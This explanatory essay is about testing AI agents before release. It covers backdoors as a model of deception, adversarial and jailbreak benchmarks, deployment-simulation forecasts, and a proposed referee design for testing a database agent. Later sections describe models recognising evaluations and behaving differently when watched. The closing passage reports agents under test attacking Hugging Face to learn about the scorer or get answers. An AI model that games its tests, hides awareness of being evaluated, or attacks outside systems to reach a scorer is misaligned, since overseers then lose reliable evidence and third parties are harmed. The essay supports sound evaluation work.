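ARC is interested in backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive models. In the analogy, D is the training distribution, f is a cooperative model, f\* is a model that only pretends to cooperate, and x\* is an input that reveals that training is over. One objection is that a deceptive model's trigger isn't chosen at random. It arises in training and depends on how the model distinguishes training from deployment.

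ARC accepts this and says that retraining probably wouldn't carry over to the real problem. Retraining works in the game because a fresh function is unlikely to share a fault that somebody put at a random place. If ordinary training made the first model deceptive, it could easily make the next thousand deceptive too. Honest mistakes could also survive retraining. If an agent mishandles shared disks because the trial databases had none, every copy retrained from its answers on similar databases would probably mishandle them too, and the copies would all vote the same way.

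In reply, ARC points to the parts of the theory that rely less on the random trigger. A mechanistic defence might recognise the machinery by which a model infers that it has left training, which would be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs. Trained networks are also hard enough to read without the exact cryptographic obfuscation, which nobody expects training to produce. Developers can watch the whole training process, which might help them much as the secret key would help a circuit's defender.

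ARC also proposes letting the attacker choose the trigger, provided it passes a test that takes a lot of resources to run, or letting the defender see the computation the attacker used to produce f\*. These seem like the right changes to try, but until someone proves results about them, the case for applying the game to real models rests mostly on decision trees.

Other researchers disagree about whether the negative result for circuits matters in practice. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers the objection that ordinary training is "not a cryptographer", but suggests that safety training might still produce by accident what an attacker would create on purpose. The circuit theorem provides no evidence for or against this hypothesis.

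*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training data. If training on those labels teaches the model a rule for recognising triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and recover the rule. A rule too hard for any efficient learner can't get into the model this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this pattern. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the secret rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

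The circuit result therefore requires an attacker with more control than data labels provide, such as one who writes the function directly. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary training. But Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of the inputs that trigger the bad behaviour, and the firm has no such examples before release.

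## Tests that withhold the inputs until scoring

The firm cannot see next year's customer inputs before release, but it can find substitutes and withhold them from one or both teams until it scores the agent. Researchers have tried this with photographs, chatbot prompts and recorded conversations.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest that anyone could enter as a defender or an attacker. Christiano was a co-author, and the rules resemble a public version of his red-team proposal. A defender submits a program that takes an image and outputs "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". An attacker breaks the program by finding one image that is plainly a bird but that the program calls a bicycle, or the reverse. Brown and colleagues call this a confident mistake, and a single one is enough to fail, as in a high-stakes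 setting.

The organisers chose this task because people can agree on the right answer. At least three human labellers check each image an attacker submits, and all must be certain that it shows one of the two objects and not the other. The object must also be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half the picture. According to Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, this labelling allows attackers to submit any image, rather than only slightly altered test images. Such labelling would have spared Redwood many of its arguments over borderline injuries. But the image requirements also exclude a bicycle half hidden behind a parked van, which a self-driving car would need to recognise.

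A program may abstain on any image an attacker sends, like the learner that declines unfamiliar inputs. The organisers also run each program on a private set of ordinary photographs and let it abstain on at most 20% of them, so that defenders cannot win with a program that always abstains.

The limit on abstaining applies only to photographs of the kind the defenders already know, so a program could win the contest by abstaining on everything unfamiliar.

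The attackers get full access to the program, including its training code and weights. Each team may submit ten images a day but can first test as many as it likes on its own copy. The organisers publish the submitted images every week, and any new defence must withstand all earlier attacks. Half of the prize money goes to the first defence that survives for 90 days, and the attackers compete for the other half. Because the attackers create the images, they know each one in advance, while the defenders do not.

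Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with 2,100 images from three known attacks. They expected some entrants to beat these attacks without solving the underlying problem, and showed how easy this was with their own "uninteresting" defence. It added random noise to each image and rounded the program's answers to 0 or 1, which completely stopped two of the three attacks.

The warm-up's scoreboard shows each program's accuracy after excluding the 20% of images on which it was least confident. An ordinary network scored 100% on clean photographs but only 1.6% and 4.0% on the two sets of images with altered pixels. An entry from January 2019 scored at least 95% on every set, and one that Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted in December 2019 scored 100% on all of them.

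According to the contest's GitHub page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, the organisers were then verifying the December entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The page still showed this notice in November 2025, almost six years later, and listed no winner of the 90-day prize, so the contest may never have got past its warm-up.

That is a pity, because the open phase would have shown whether a program with a perfect score against fixed attacks could withstand new ones devised by people. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also mostly done well in their original evaluations, so there is little reason to assume that the program would have held up.

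### Attacks the defenders have not trained on

A referee can also withhold a whole kind of attack. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels in their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. In most research, image classifiers are trained and tested against the same attack, usually a tiny change to every pixel. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, tests classifiers against eight other attacks, which defenders must not train on.

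The attacks cover a photograph with snow, wood grain or coloured polygons, for example, or make it look pixelated. Each has adjustable settings δ, such as the brightness of every snowflake. An attacking program starts with an image x, produces an altered image A(x, δ), and uses the classifier's gradients to find the settings that do the most damage. A limit on the size of δ keeps the picture recognisable to people. If Acc(A, f) is the share of images that the classifier f still gets right under attack A, the benchmark's score is the average over the eight attacks:

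UA2(f) = (1/8) × Σ Acc(A, f)

The following results come from the paper's expanded 2023 version. ResNet-50 is a standard image classifier, and the ConvNeXt models are newer ones.

| Classifier | Ordinary images | Tiny pixel changes | Eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained against tiny pixel changes | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
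| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained against tiny pixel changes | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |

Adversarial training made ResNet-50 more resistant to attacks it had not been trained on, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by more than 20 percentage points. ConvNeXt-V2-large scored almost twice as high against those unfamiliar attacks without any adversarial training, even though it failed completely against the familiar attack, which makes tiny pixel changes. Resistance to the familiar attack was therefore a poor guide to resistance to the others. Even the highest score in the main results was only 27.7%, meaning that the attacks succeeded on more than 70% of images.

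Too much training against one attack can even make a model worse against others. In the first version of the paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers against increasingly strong pixel changes. Moving from one strength to a higher one raised the score against that attack from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the average against six unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. These scores use a different scale from the table's. A red team that keeps finding the same kind of failure might do similar harm to the database agent.

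The average also hides large differences between attacks. The ConvNeXt-base model in the table classified 47.9% of images correctly under the wood-grain attack but only 2.5% under the polygon attack. Its average of 22.3% is a reasonable summary if the eight attacks are equally likely, but an adversary who could choose would always use the polygon attack.

The benchmark keeps only the defenders uninformed, and it relies on a rule to do so. The attacking program has full access to the classifier and sees each image before altering it. The defenders could look up all eight attacks, since Kaufmann and colleagues published them along with eleven more for tuning and further tests. A developer can follow the rule and still prefer methods that happen to do well against those eight.

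The firm could keep a secret list instead. For example, its teams might work on stale backups and clock changes while the referee held back every fault that involves access permissions. This would test whether the agent had learned to be careful in general or only with backups and clocks. But the list would still contain only faults that somebody had thought of.

### Training on earlier data and scoring on later data

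If the inputs are dated, the referee doesn't have to invent test inputs. The blue team trains on everything up to a certain day, and the referee scores the model on what came afterwards. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) did this in *JailbreaksOverTime* with detectors that screen a chatbot's prompts for jailbreaks. Their dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023.

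A detector trained on the first month of data and left unchanged for the next nine months missed a growing share of jailbreaks, rising from 0.2% to 5.5%. A test at the end of the first month would have understated the later miss rate by a factor of more than 25.

Retraining recovered most of the loss. Piet and colleagues set each detector to raise false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts. Over the whole period, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks, while one retrained every week with correct labels caught 99.7%.

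The weekly retraining worked just as well without human labels. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained its successor on those labels. Piet and colleagues attribute the result to how slowly jailbreaks change. A detector that can recognise last week's jailbreaks can also recognise most of this week's, so most of its labels are correct.

The self-trained detector could not get its false-alarm rate down to 0.1% when it started with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining, but only 95.5% with retraining every two months, which was no better than not retraining it.

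The self-trained detector also needs jailbreaks to change gradually. Piet and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks from two automated methods absent from the dataset. Among the prompts that drew out a harmful answer, it caught 10% for one method and 14% for the other.

A second system did better on these, catching 51% and 79%. After the chatbot gives a harmful answer, the system isolates the part of the prompt that might be a reusable jailbreak and checks whether that part also works with other forbidden requests. The researchers expect it to catch a new jailbreak on its first use or soon after. This helps limit repeated misuse, but like weekly retraining, it comes too late in a high-stakes setting.

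The rise from 0.2% to 5.5% does not measure real traffic either, because chatbot companies do not release their users' prompts and Piet and colleagues built much of the dataset themselves. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The researchers simulated ten uses a day, favouring templates with many votes or fast-growing vote counts, and paired each use with a harmful request from another source. The same templates therefore recur week after week, which probably makes the jailbreaks easier for the self-trained detector to catch than they would be in practice.

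The jailbreak writers were trying to fool chatbots, and Piet and colleagues assume that these writers knew nothing about the detector. In terms of the game, this means D did not depend on f, which would not hold for attackers who study the detector. The researchers also had all ten months of data while designing their methods, so the test withheld future data only from the detectors.

For the database agent, the firm could train on jobs from customers who joined before June and test on jobs from customers who joined later. But if it had already used the later customers' jobs to choose which precautions to build in, the result would be too favourable.

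### Forecasting from past conversations

A developer with an existing product can also use what people sent to the previous model to predict how the next one will behave. OpenAI researchers described tests of this kind in December 2025. In June 2026 they followed up with a comparison of forecasts and results. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Their method works as follows:

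1. Take a random sample of conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another language model check the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show each kind is the forecast.
4. After release, check a sample of the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

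For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including these five:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

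Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 is in the last row of the table, where the true rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues say errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

The forecasts were better at getting the direction of large changes right. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the forecasts had the correct direction in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of 13.

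For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers mainly need a forecast when a rate is about to change, so the method is more useful than its average accuracy suggests.

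These forecasts were also not strictly made before release. Williams and colleagues registered a set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, but then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the outcomes the next day, so nobody could have adjusted the new forecasts to fit the results. Neither set was significantly better than assuming no change.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own release, so that any remaining error could not come from a change in what users were asking. Most of the largest errors remained, which means they came from differences between the simulation and the real product. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Distribution shift apparently mattered less than expected, at least for ordinary chats and releases a few months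 apart.

Older conversations give some idea of what happens over a longer gap. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For three recent models, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. But for six kinds of misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Sheahan and Carroll point out that WildChat contains little such work and that its conversations are mostly short.

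Recorded traffic omits uses that have not yet emerged. Hardly anyone in 2023 was asking a chatbot to move a company's live database to a new server, so a developer who sampled ten times as many conversations would still have learned almost nothing about how a model would handle the job. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden expansion in what models can do. People make new requests as models gain abilities, and a firm is likely to be least sure how its agent will handle those requests.

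Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulations, like any test of limited size, are unlikely to include very rare failures. OpenAI therefore recommends traditional evaluations for rare but severe risks, and the simulation for the range of problems likely to arise in ordinary use.

Agents are harder to test this way because their actions depend on systems outside the conversation. If the firm replayed old jobs on customers' live databases, the unreleased agent might delete one during the test. Williams and colleagues suggest having another language model imitate the outside systems. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and used a judge model to try to tell real sessions from simulated ones. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing,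 when the simulator also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a record of past tool calls and read-only access to network services.

That is impressive, but a simulated backup can look convincing without failing the way the real one does. The firm would care more about whether the simulation predicted how many databases would be lost. Still, a model rarely identifies replayed conversations as tests, which is an advantage if it behaves differently when it detects one.

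According to the researchers' LessWrong post, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI has used the method to inform decisions about safeguards and releases. Those decisions rest on the old conversations, which come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and which the blue team can read in advance. Only the check after release uses inputs that nobody had beforehand, and by then the model is already in use.

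### What the red teams knew

None of these four tests had a red team search for failures without access to the inputs the referee would use to score the model.

| Test | Did the red team lack the scoring inputs? | What the blue team lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Bird-or-bicycle contest | No, it wrote them | The attackers' next images |
| ImageNet-UA | No, it had each image and the classifier | Permission to train on the eight attacks |
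| JailbreaksOverTime | There was no separate red team | Prompts from after the training period |
| OpenAI's forecasts | There was no red team | Conversations from after release |

The contest and ImageNet-UA measure how a model performs against an informed attacker. The tests on later prompts and conversations are closer to ordinary use, but no red team searched for failures beforehand, so these tests cannot show whether a search before release would have prevented the failures after it.

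In the final stage of the contest described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), entrants had to choose an attack method without knowing the test images. Each submitted a program that generated attacks, and the organisers ran it on 5,000 private images. Human markers then judged whether each altered image still showed the same thing and how good it looked.

The attackers' programs saw each image before altering it, and the contest ranked attackers, so its results are weak evidence of how safe any particular classifier was. The firm could still borrow the idea by having its red team write a program that takes any company's set-up and generates difficult jobs for it. The referee could then run that program on customers neither team had seen. This would show whether the red team's methods work beyond the trial companies, but not how often a real customer would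 send such a job.

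## Building a test that keeps both teams uninformed

The firm could test its database agent in a way that leaves both the red team and the blue team uninformed. It would need simulated companies, each a small network of virtual machines with invented customers, staff accounts, backups and several years of logs. The construction has six steps:

1. Choose a catastrophe that is unambiguous, takes competence to cause, and harms nobody in a simulation.
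2. List the ways deployment may differ from training.
3. Have a referee draw the withheld deployment set from a family that both teams know only in outline.
4. Fix what each team may see, its budget and its number of rounds.
5. Fix how useful the system must remain.
6. Score once, then retire the set.

The firm pays an outside referee to build 60 simulated companies. The referee shows 20 to both teams, uses 10 for calibration and withholds 30 for the final scoring. The agent does 100 jobs, or episodes, in each company, so the final scoring covers 3,000 episodes.

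### A catastrophe that a script can check

In this test, a catastrophe means the agent has destroyed the last recoverable copy of a record the company must keep. The referee lists those records before each episode and afterwards runs a script that tries to restore them from whatever the agent has left. If even one record can't be restored, the episode counts as a catastrophe. This rule avoids arguments about whether a loss was bad enough, like those people had about borderline injuries in Redwood Research's work.

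Each company keeps at least two copies of its data, and destroying all of them usually takes several steps, so an agent too weak to do its assigned work is usually too weak to cause the catastrophe. A capable agent could still destroy every copy by mistake. The referee therefore counts every loss, then reads the agent's commands and reasoning, and separately reports the episodes in which the agent knew it was deleting the last copy.

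The blue team shouldn't be able to win by changing a permission. If the firm could prevent every loss by taking away the agent's permission to delete, it should do that and skip the test. One job in five therefore requires the agent to delete something, such as expired records or old backups. Open Philanthropy gives similar advice about control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would stop a model trying to sabotage its developers. It prefers settings where standard security measures are not enough.

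### What the teams know in advance

The referee lists the ways customers may differ by interviewing database engineers in several countries, reading published accounts of data losses, and asking a hosting company what arrangements its customers use. None of the engineers has worked for either team. The list has 12 headings, including where a company keeps its backups, how it names and dates files, who holds which permissions, and what routine clean-up it asks for. Each heading has five settings. Three of them appear among the 20 shown companies, and the referee holds back the other two.

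Both teams get the headings but not the held-back settings. A real firm knows that its customers' backup arrangements will vary, so teams without the headings would know less than the firm does. If the teams had all 60 settings, they could fix each one in turn.

Each company is defined by one setting under each heading, which allows about 244 million companies. The referee chose every setting, but a random draw determines how they are combined, and some dangers arise only in combination. This partly answers the objection that a referee who invents inputs is just a third party making guesses.

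For example, all 20 companies shown keep their backups on a separate system, but one of the settings held back puts them on the same disk as the live data. Both teams could have foreseen this, because a competent red team would try it after seeing the heading about backups.

Neither team would have foreseen the other example. An engineer in Bangkok tells the referee that her company's accounting software dates files by the Thai calendar, in which 2026 is the year 2569. The referee adds this setting under file names and dates. Another setting, listed under routine clean-up, asks the agent to remove files with impossible dates, left behind by a server with a faulty clock. The referee had not planned this combination either, but in a company with both settings, every good backup appears to come from five centuries in the future.

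### Too close or too far

The referee still has to decide how unfamiliar the withheld companies should be. If every setting has appeared among the shown companies, the test is an ordinary held-out test, like Redwood's, which used new snippets from the same fan-fiction archive. If every setting is new, a failure is weak evidence against the agent, because even an excellent agent might lose data at a company that runs an undocumented mainframe from 1985.

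The right distance depends partly on what the firm wants to learn. If it wants to forecast how often the agent will fail, it should choose test companies that resemble next year's customers as closely as possible. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for forecasts from the older public collection WildChat. If the firm wants to find out whether the teams' preparations work on cases they haven't seen, it needs test companies with something new, even if they are less typical of its customers.

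The simulated customers must not be strange in ways that no real customer would be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a test without failures puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment unless some assumption links the test to deployment, because all the harm could come from a kind of input that is rare in the test and common afterwards. This test assumes that real customers combine roughly the settings that the engineers and the hosting company described.

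Within those limits, the referee can use two reference agents to set the distance. The first is careless. An engineer has taken an older agent and removed its habit of checking the backups before it deletes anything. The second checks every copy several times, which makes it safe but too slow to sell. The referee builds each of the ten calibration companies in three versions, with one, four or eight new settings, and runs both agents in all of them. The results might look like this:

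| New settings per company | Careless agent loses data | Careful agent loses data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 company in 10 | 0 in 10 |
| 4 | 7 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 8 | 9 in 10 | 9 in 10 |

Kaur's method shows why the middle row is best. Let q₁ be the chance that a company exposes the careless agent, and q₀ the chance that it exposes the careful one. When an unknown agent gets through a company without a loss, the odds that it is the careless one change by a factor of

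(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

With one new setting, the factor is 0.9, so a company without a loss provides almost no evidence. With eight, the factor is exactly 1 because the two agents fail equally often, so neither a loss nor the absence of one helps tell them apart. With four, the factor is one third, and a loss makes the careless agent seven times more likely. The referee therefore gives each withheld company four new settings.

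Ten companies are enough only to rule out a badly chosen distance, because seven losses in ten are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The engineer also chose the careless agent's fault, and a distance that exposes it may not expose others. Spreading the 30 withheld companies over several distances would make the test less dependent on one choice and show roughly where the agent starts to fail, but it would leave only about ten companies at each distance.

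The referee should not calibrate with the firm's own agent, because choosing the companies by how that agent performs would make the deployment distribution depend on the model.

Counting new settings is a crude measure of distance, but more sophisticated measures also have problems. Kaur compared prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries, using word counts and a neural network's representations of the text. On both measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The referee could learn from a comparison like this that the simulated staff write nothing like real staff, but could easily miss that one of two nearly identical networks keeps its backups on the wrong disk.

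### What the referee does before scoring

Once the distance is fixed, the referee draws the 30 companies at random, before seeing the agent. An engineer works through each company's jobs with the same tools the agent will have. If the engineer cannot find a safe way to do a job, the referee replaces that job. The Thai backups pass this check because anyone who opens them can see that they hold last week's orders.

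The referee next publishes a cryptographic hash of the companies and jobs, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the files but no longer matches if anyone alters them. Both teams can later use it to confirm that the referee did not swap in easier or harder companies after seeing the agent.

The firm should also commit itself in advance. Kaur recommends registering which harms the test covers, what failure rates it should detect, how the testers will draw the inputs, and what decision will follow from each result. Otherwise a firm that had hoped for no losses could see three and then decide that three was acceptable. Kaur also wants independent bodies to keep withheld test material under controlled access, because public test sets eventually become saturated. A separate recommendation is that outsiders carry out the evaluation, since better methods cannot remove a developer's conflict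 of interest in testing its own product.

The rules on access are as follows:

| | Blue team | Red team | Referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 headings and 20 shown companies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's weights and safeguards | Yes | Yes | Not before the draw |
| Settings held back | No | No | Yes |
| 10 calibration companies | No | No | Yes |
| 30 withheld companies | No | No | Yes |

The red team gets the agent's weights because the test only needs to hide the deployment inputs. The team has five rounds of up to 2,000 episodes each, which it can run in the shown companies or in companies it builds. After each round, the blue team has a week to retrain the agent. Without a fixed budget, nobody could compare two red-teaming methods, and finding few or no failures in the last round might mean only that the red team had run out of money. Five rounds are better than one long round because Redwood's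 contractors reused the same tricks when the classifier stayed the same.

The referee keeps three versions of the agent for scoring: the one from before the first round, the final one, and one that the blue team has trained for just as long on ordinary jobs. If the second and third score equally well, the red team's discoveries helped no more than extra training on ordinary jobs would have.

Before scoring, the red team also gives the referee a sealed list of the kinds of failure it expects in the withheld companies. If the final agent then loses data from a cause on the list, the red team had anticipated the danger and the blue team's repair was not good enough. If the cause isn't on the list, the search missed it. These faults need different remedies, and the number of losses alone would not distinguish them.

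### Keeping the agent useful

An agent that refuses every job loses no data, so the test must also measure usefulness. The bird-or-bicycle contest limited how often a program could abstain, but only on familiar kinds of photograph. The firm should instead measure usefulness in the withheld companies, where the agent has the most reason to refuse.

An agent required to complete 80% of all jobs could still refuse every job in six of the 30 companies, probably the six strangest. The referee would then record no losses in the companies the test was built to examine. A second rule prevents this by requiring the agent to complete at least 60% of the jobs in each company.

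The agent should sometimes stop and ask. When it does, this counts as the right answer if the engineer who checked the job also needed to ask the company's staff a question. Otherwise, the job counts as incomplete. This rewards the agent for being cautious when the instructions are unclear, but not for sending every deletion to a human.

The percentages are commercial decisions, and the firm has to make them before it sees the results. An agent that misses either target fails the test, however safe it is. Otherwise the blue team could stop the losses just by making the agent more and more cautious. Open Philanthropy likewise wants new tests of harmful behaviour to measure how much general capability a model loses when its developers train that behaviour away.

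The restoration script can't tell whether the agent did a job well, so the referee may need a language model to judge that. The model should be different from any the blue team used in training, so that an agent can't score well merely by having learned the quirks of its training judge. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that followed this rule. The researchers trained agents on scores from one of two language models, then had the other score them for safety and helpfulness on 72 withheld tasks.

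### Scoring once

The referee runs all three versions of the agent in the 30 companies at the same time. Leaving out the version that trained on ordinary jobs, suppose the results are:

| Withheld companies | Lost data before red teaming | Lost data after red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| 6 with backups on the live disk | 4 | 0 |
| 2 with Thai dates and the clean-up job | 2 | 2 |
| 22 others | 4 | 3 |

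The red team's work helped where the team had foreseen the difference. It did not help with the Thai backups, and the drop from four to three among the other companies is too small to mean much. The final agent lost data at five companies, so the firm should not release it. Even if it had lost none, 3,000 episodes would be far too few to show that losses are as rare as one in a billion.

The blue team will want to fix the five failures and try again. The referee should not reuse the same companies, because the team would be preparing for inputs it had already seen. Even reporting only "pass" or "fail" reveals information about the test if the team can keep submitting. Suppose an unsafe agent has a 30% chance of getting through all 30 companies without a loss. If the blue team submits five versions that are no safer, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is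 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Versions of one agent tend to fail in the same places, so the real figure would be lower, but it would rise with every attempt.

After scoring, the referee retires the set and publishes it so that outsiders can check the losses and future teams can train on the companies. The next test will need new settings as well as new companies, because everybody will know about the Thai calendar. Replacing both is expensive, but a reused test would become easier each time without the agents becoming any safer.

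### Other ways the withheld companies leak

A withheld set can leak even if nobody outside the referee's office has opened a file. For example, if a member of the blue team helped to build the simulator, the withheld companies will reflect assumptions that the blue team already holds. Neither team should therefore share staff with the referee. Open Philanthropy allows the same people to be the red team and the blue team in a control evaluation, and the firm could allow this too, though this would bring in fewer fresh ideas.

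Language models make shared authorship harder to avoid. The referee will probably have a model write the thousands of emails, log entries and customer records that a simulated company needs, and the blue team may use the same model to create practice companies. The test and practice companies would then resemble each other in ways nobody intended. Just as Redwood's classifier may have learned the style of its attackers, an agent could learn that emails in a certain style come with a trap.

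A model's style is also hard to remove. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. The answers depended partly on which model had written the transcript, which accounted for about 11% of the variation in the scores for real transcripts. Most of this effect remained after the researchers replaced up to the last nine messages with new ones from the model doing the judging. The referee should therefore use several models to write the companies' files, and include real text with the names removed where it can get permission.

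Public data is a subtler problem because the agent's underlying language model was probably trained on many published accounts of data losses, and the referee used such accounts to choose settings. This overlap is fair, since the agent will have the same knowledge when it works for real customers. It becomes unfair if a withheld company matches a famous incident so closely that the agent can recall the outcome. To prevent this, the referee can take the cause of the loss from the published account and change everything else. Later models may also be trained on the retired set once it is public, which is another reason not to score them on it.

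### Agents that recognise a test

The agent itself may notice that a company isn't real, which could bias the result in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which examines an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes the belief that an environment is simulated from the belief that somebody is testing the model's alignment. An agent that thinks the customers are imaginary may delete their data carelessly, so the test will overstate the risk. The test will understate the risk if the agent takes unusual care, as it may when it thinks somebody is checking whether it can be trusted.

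In transcripts from the investigation's simulated environments, models often described the services as real in one place and simulated in another. All the models except GPT-6 Astra called them real more often than simulated.

Models are good at recognising tests when asked directly. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported values of up to 0.83 on 1,000 transcripts, and up to 0.95 on those where the model acted as an agent. In 2026, Li and colleagues found values from 0.76 to 0.89 for 12 models. The newest model scored highest at each of the three companies whose models they compared over time. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted.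 This holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in traditional tests with its behaviour in real ChatGPT conversations, and the differences were very large:

| | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A detector classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
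| The model reasons about how others will check its work | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The middle row covers only alignment tests. On all three measures, replayed conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real ones, so a test doesn't have to be obvious. The detector seemed to rely mainly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py", so the simulated companies should not contain such cues.

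A model's statements are an unreliable guide to what it has noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models. Activations at each model's best layer distinguished test prompts from ordinary chats with an AUROC above 0.7, yet a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. That figure depends on how the judge scores outputs. The judge had used a four-point scale with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt, and it flagged about 3–6% of outputs from the later versions of the Olmo models. On a scale from 0 to 100, it scored more than half of those versions' outputs above zero.

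Models' stated awareness of being tested also rises during training. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports an increase from 20% to 80%. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

It is less clear whether this awareness changes behaviour. Heidari and colleagues cite one study in which stating it had little effect, and others in which it made models refuse more requests or take fewer covert actions. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. Their models mentioned being tested in 12.6–51.8% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. Holding 5,000 neurons at their usual values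 cut this to at most 1.4%, and one model they examined closely also refused fewer harmful requests. The loss of these statements accounted for only 4–10% of the drop in refusals, while about half came from the same neurons' direct contribution to refusing. So if a model behaves worse after researchers suppress its awareness of being tested, the intervention may also have directly weakened its tendency to refuse.

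The referee can't count on keeping the agent from realizing it's being tested, so it's better to remove the causes of suspicion from the companies. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. An odd job that makes the agent suspicious in the test would also make it suspicious at a real customer, so the test still represents deployment. But a server with no traffic, or 40 employees who all joined on the same day, would raise suspicion only in the test.

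Removing such clues is slow. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tested a method in which a language model repeatedly criticises and rewrites each step of a simulated scenario. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the share of comparisons in which the simulation looked more realistic than real use from 10% to 26%. A share of 50% would mean that the two were equally convincing. The paper also describes running the tested model inside the software that surrounds it in real use, so that its instructions and tools look the same. The firm can easily do this because it wrote that software.

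The referee can also measure how often the model still appears to recognize the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model's output mentions being tested in its developer's safety tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak tests. The firm could make the same comparison between the simulated companies and its trial customers. A large gap would be a good reason to distrust the score, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

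### Keeping the scorer out of reach

An agent that suspects it is being tested may also take an interest in how the test works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their main motive was to understand the scorer, but *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that Hugging Face thinks they were after the answers.

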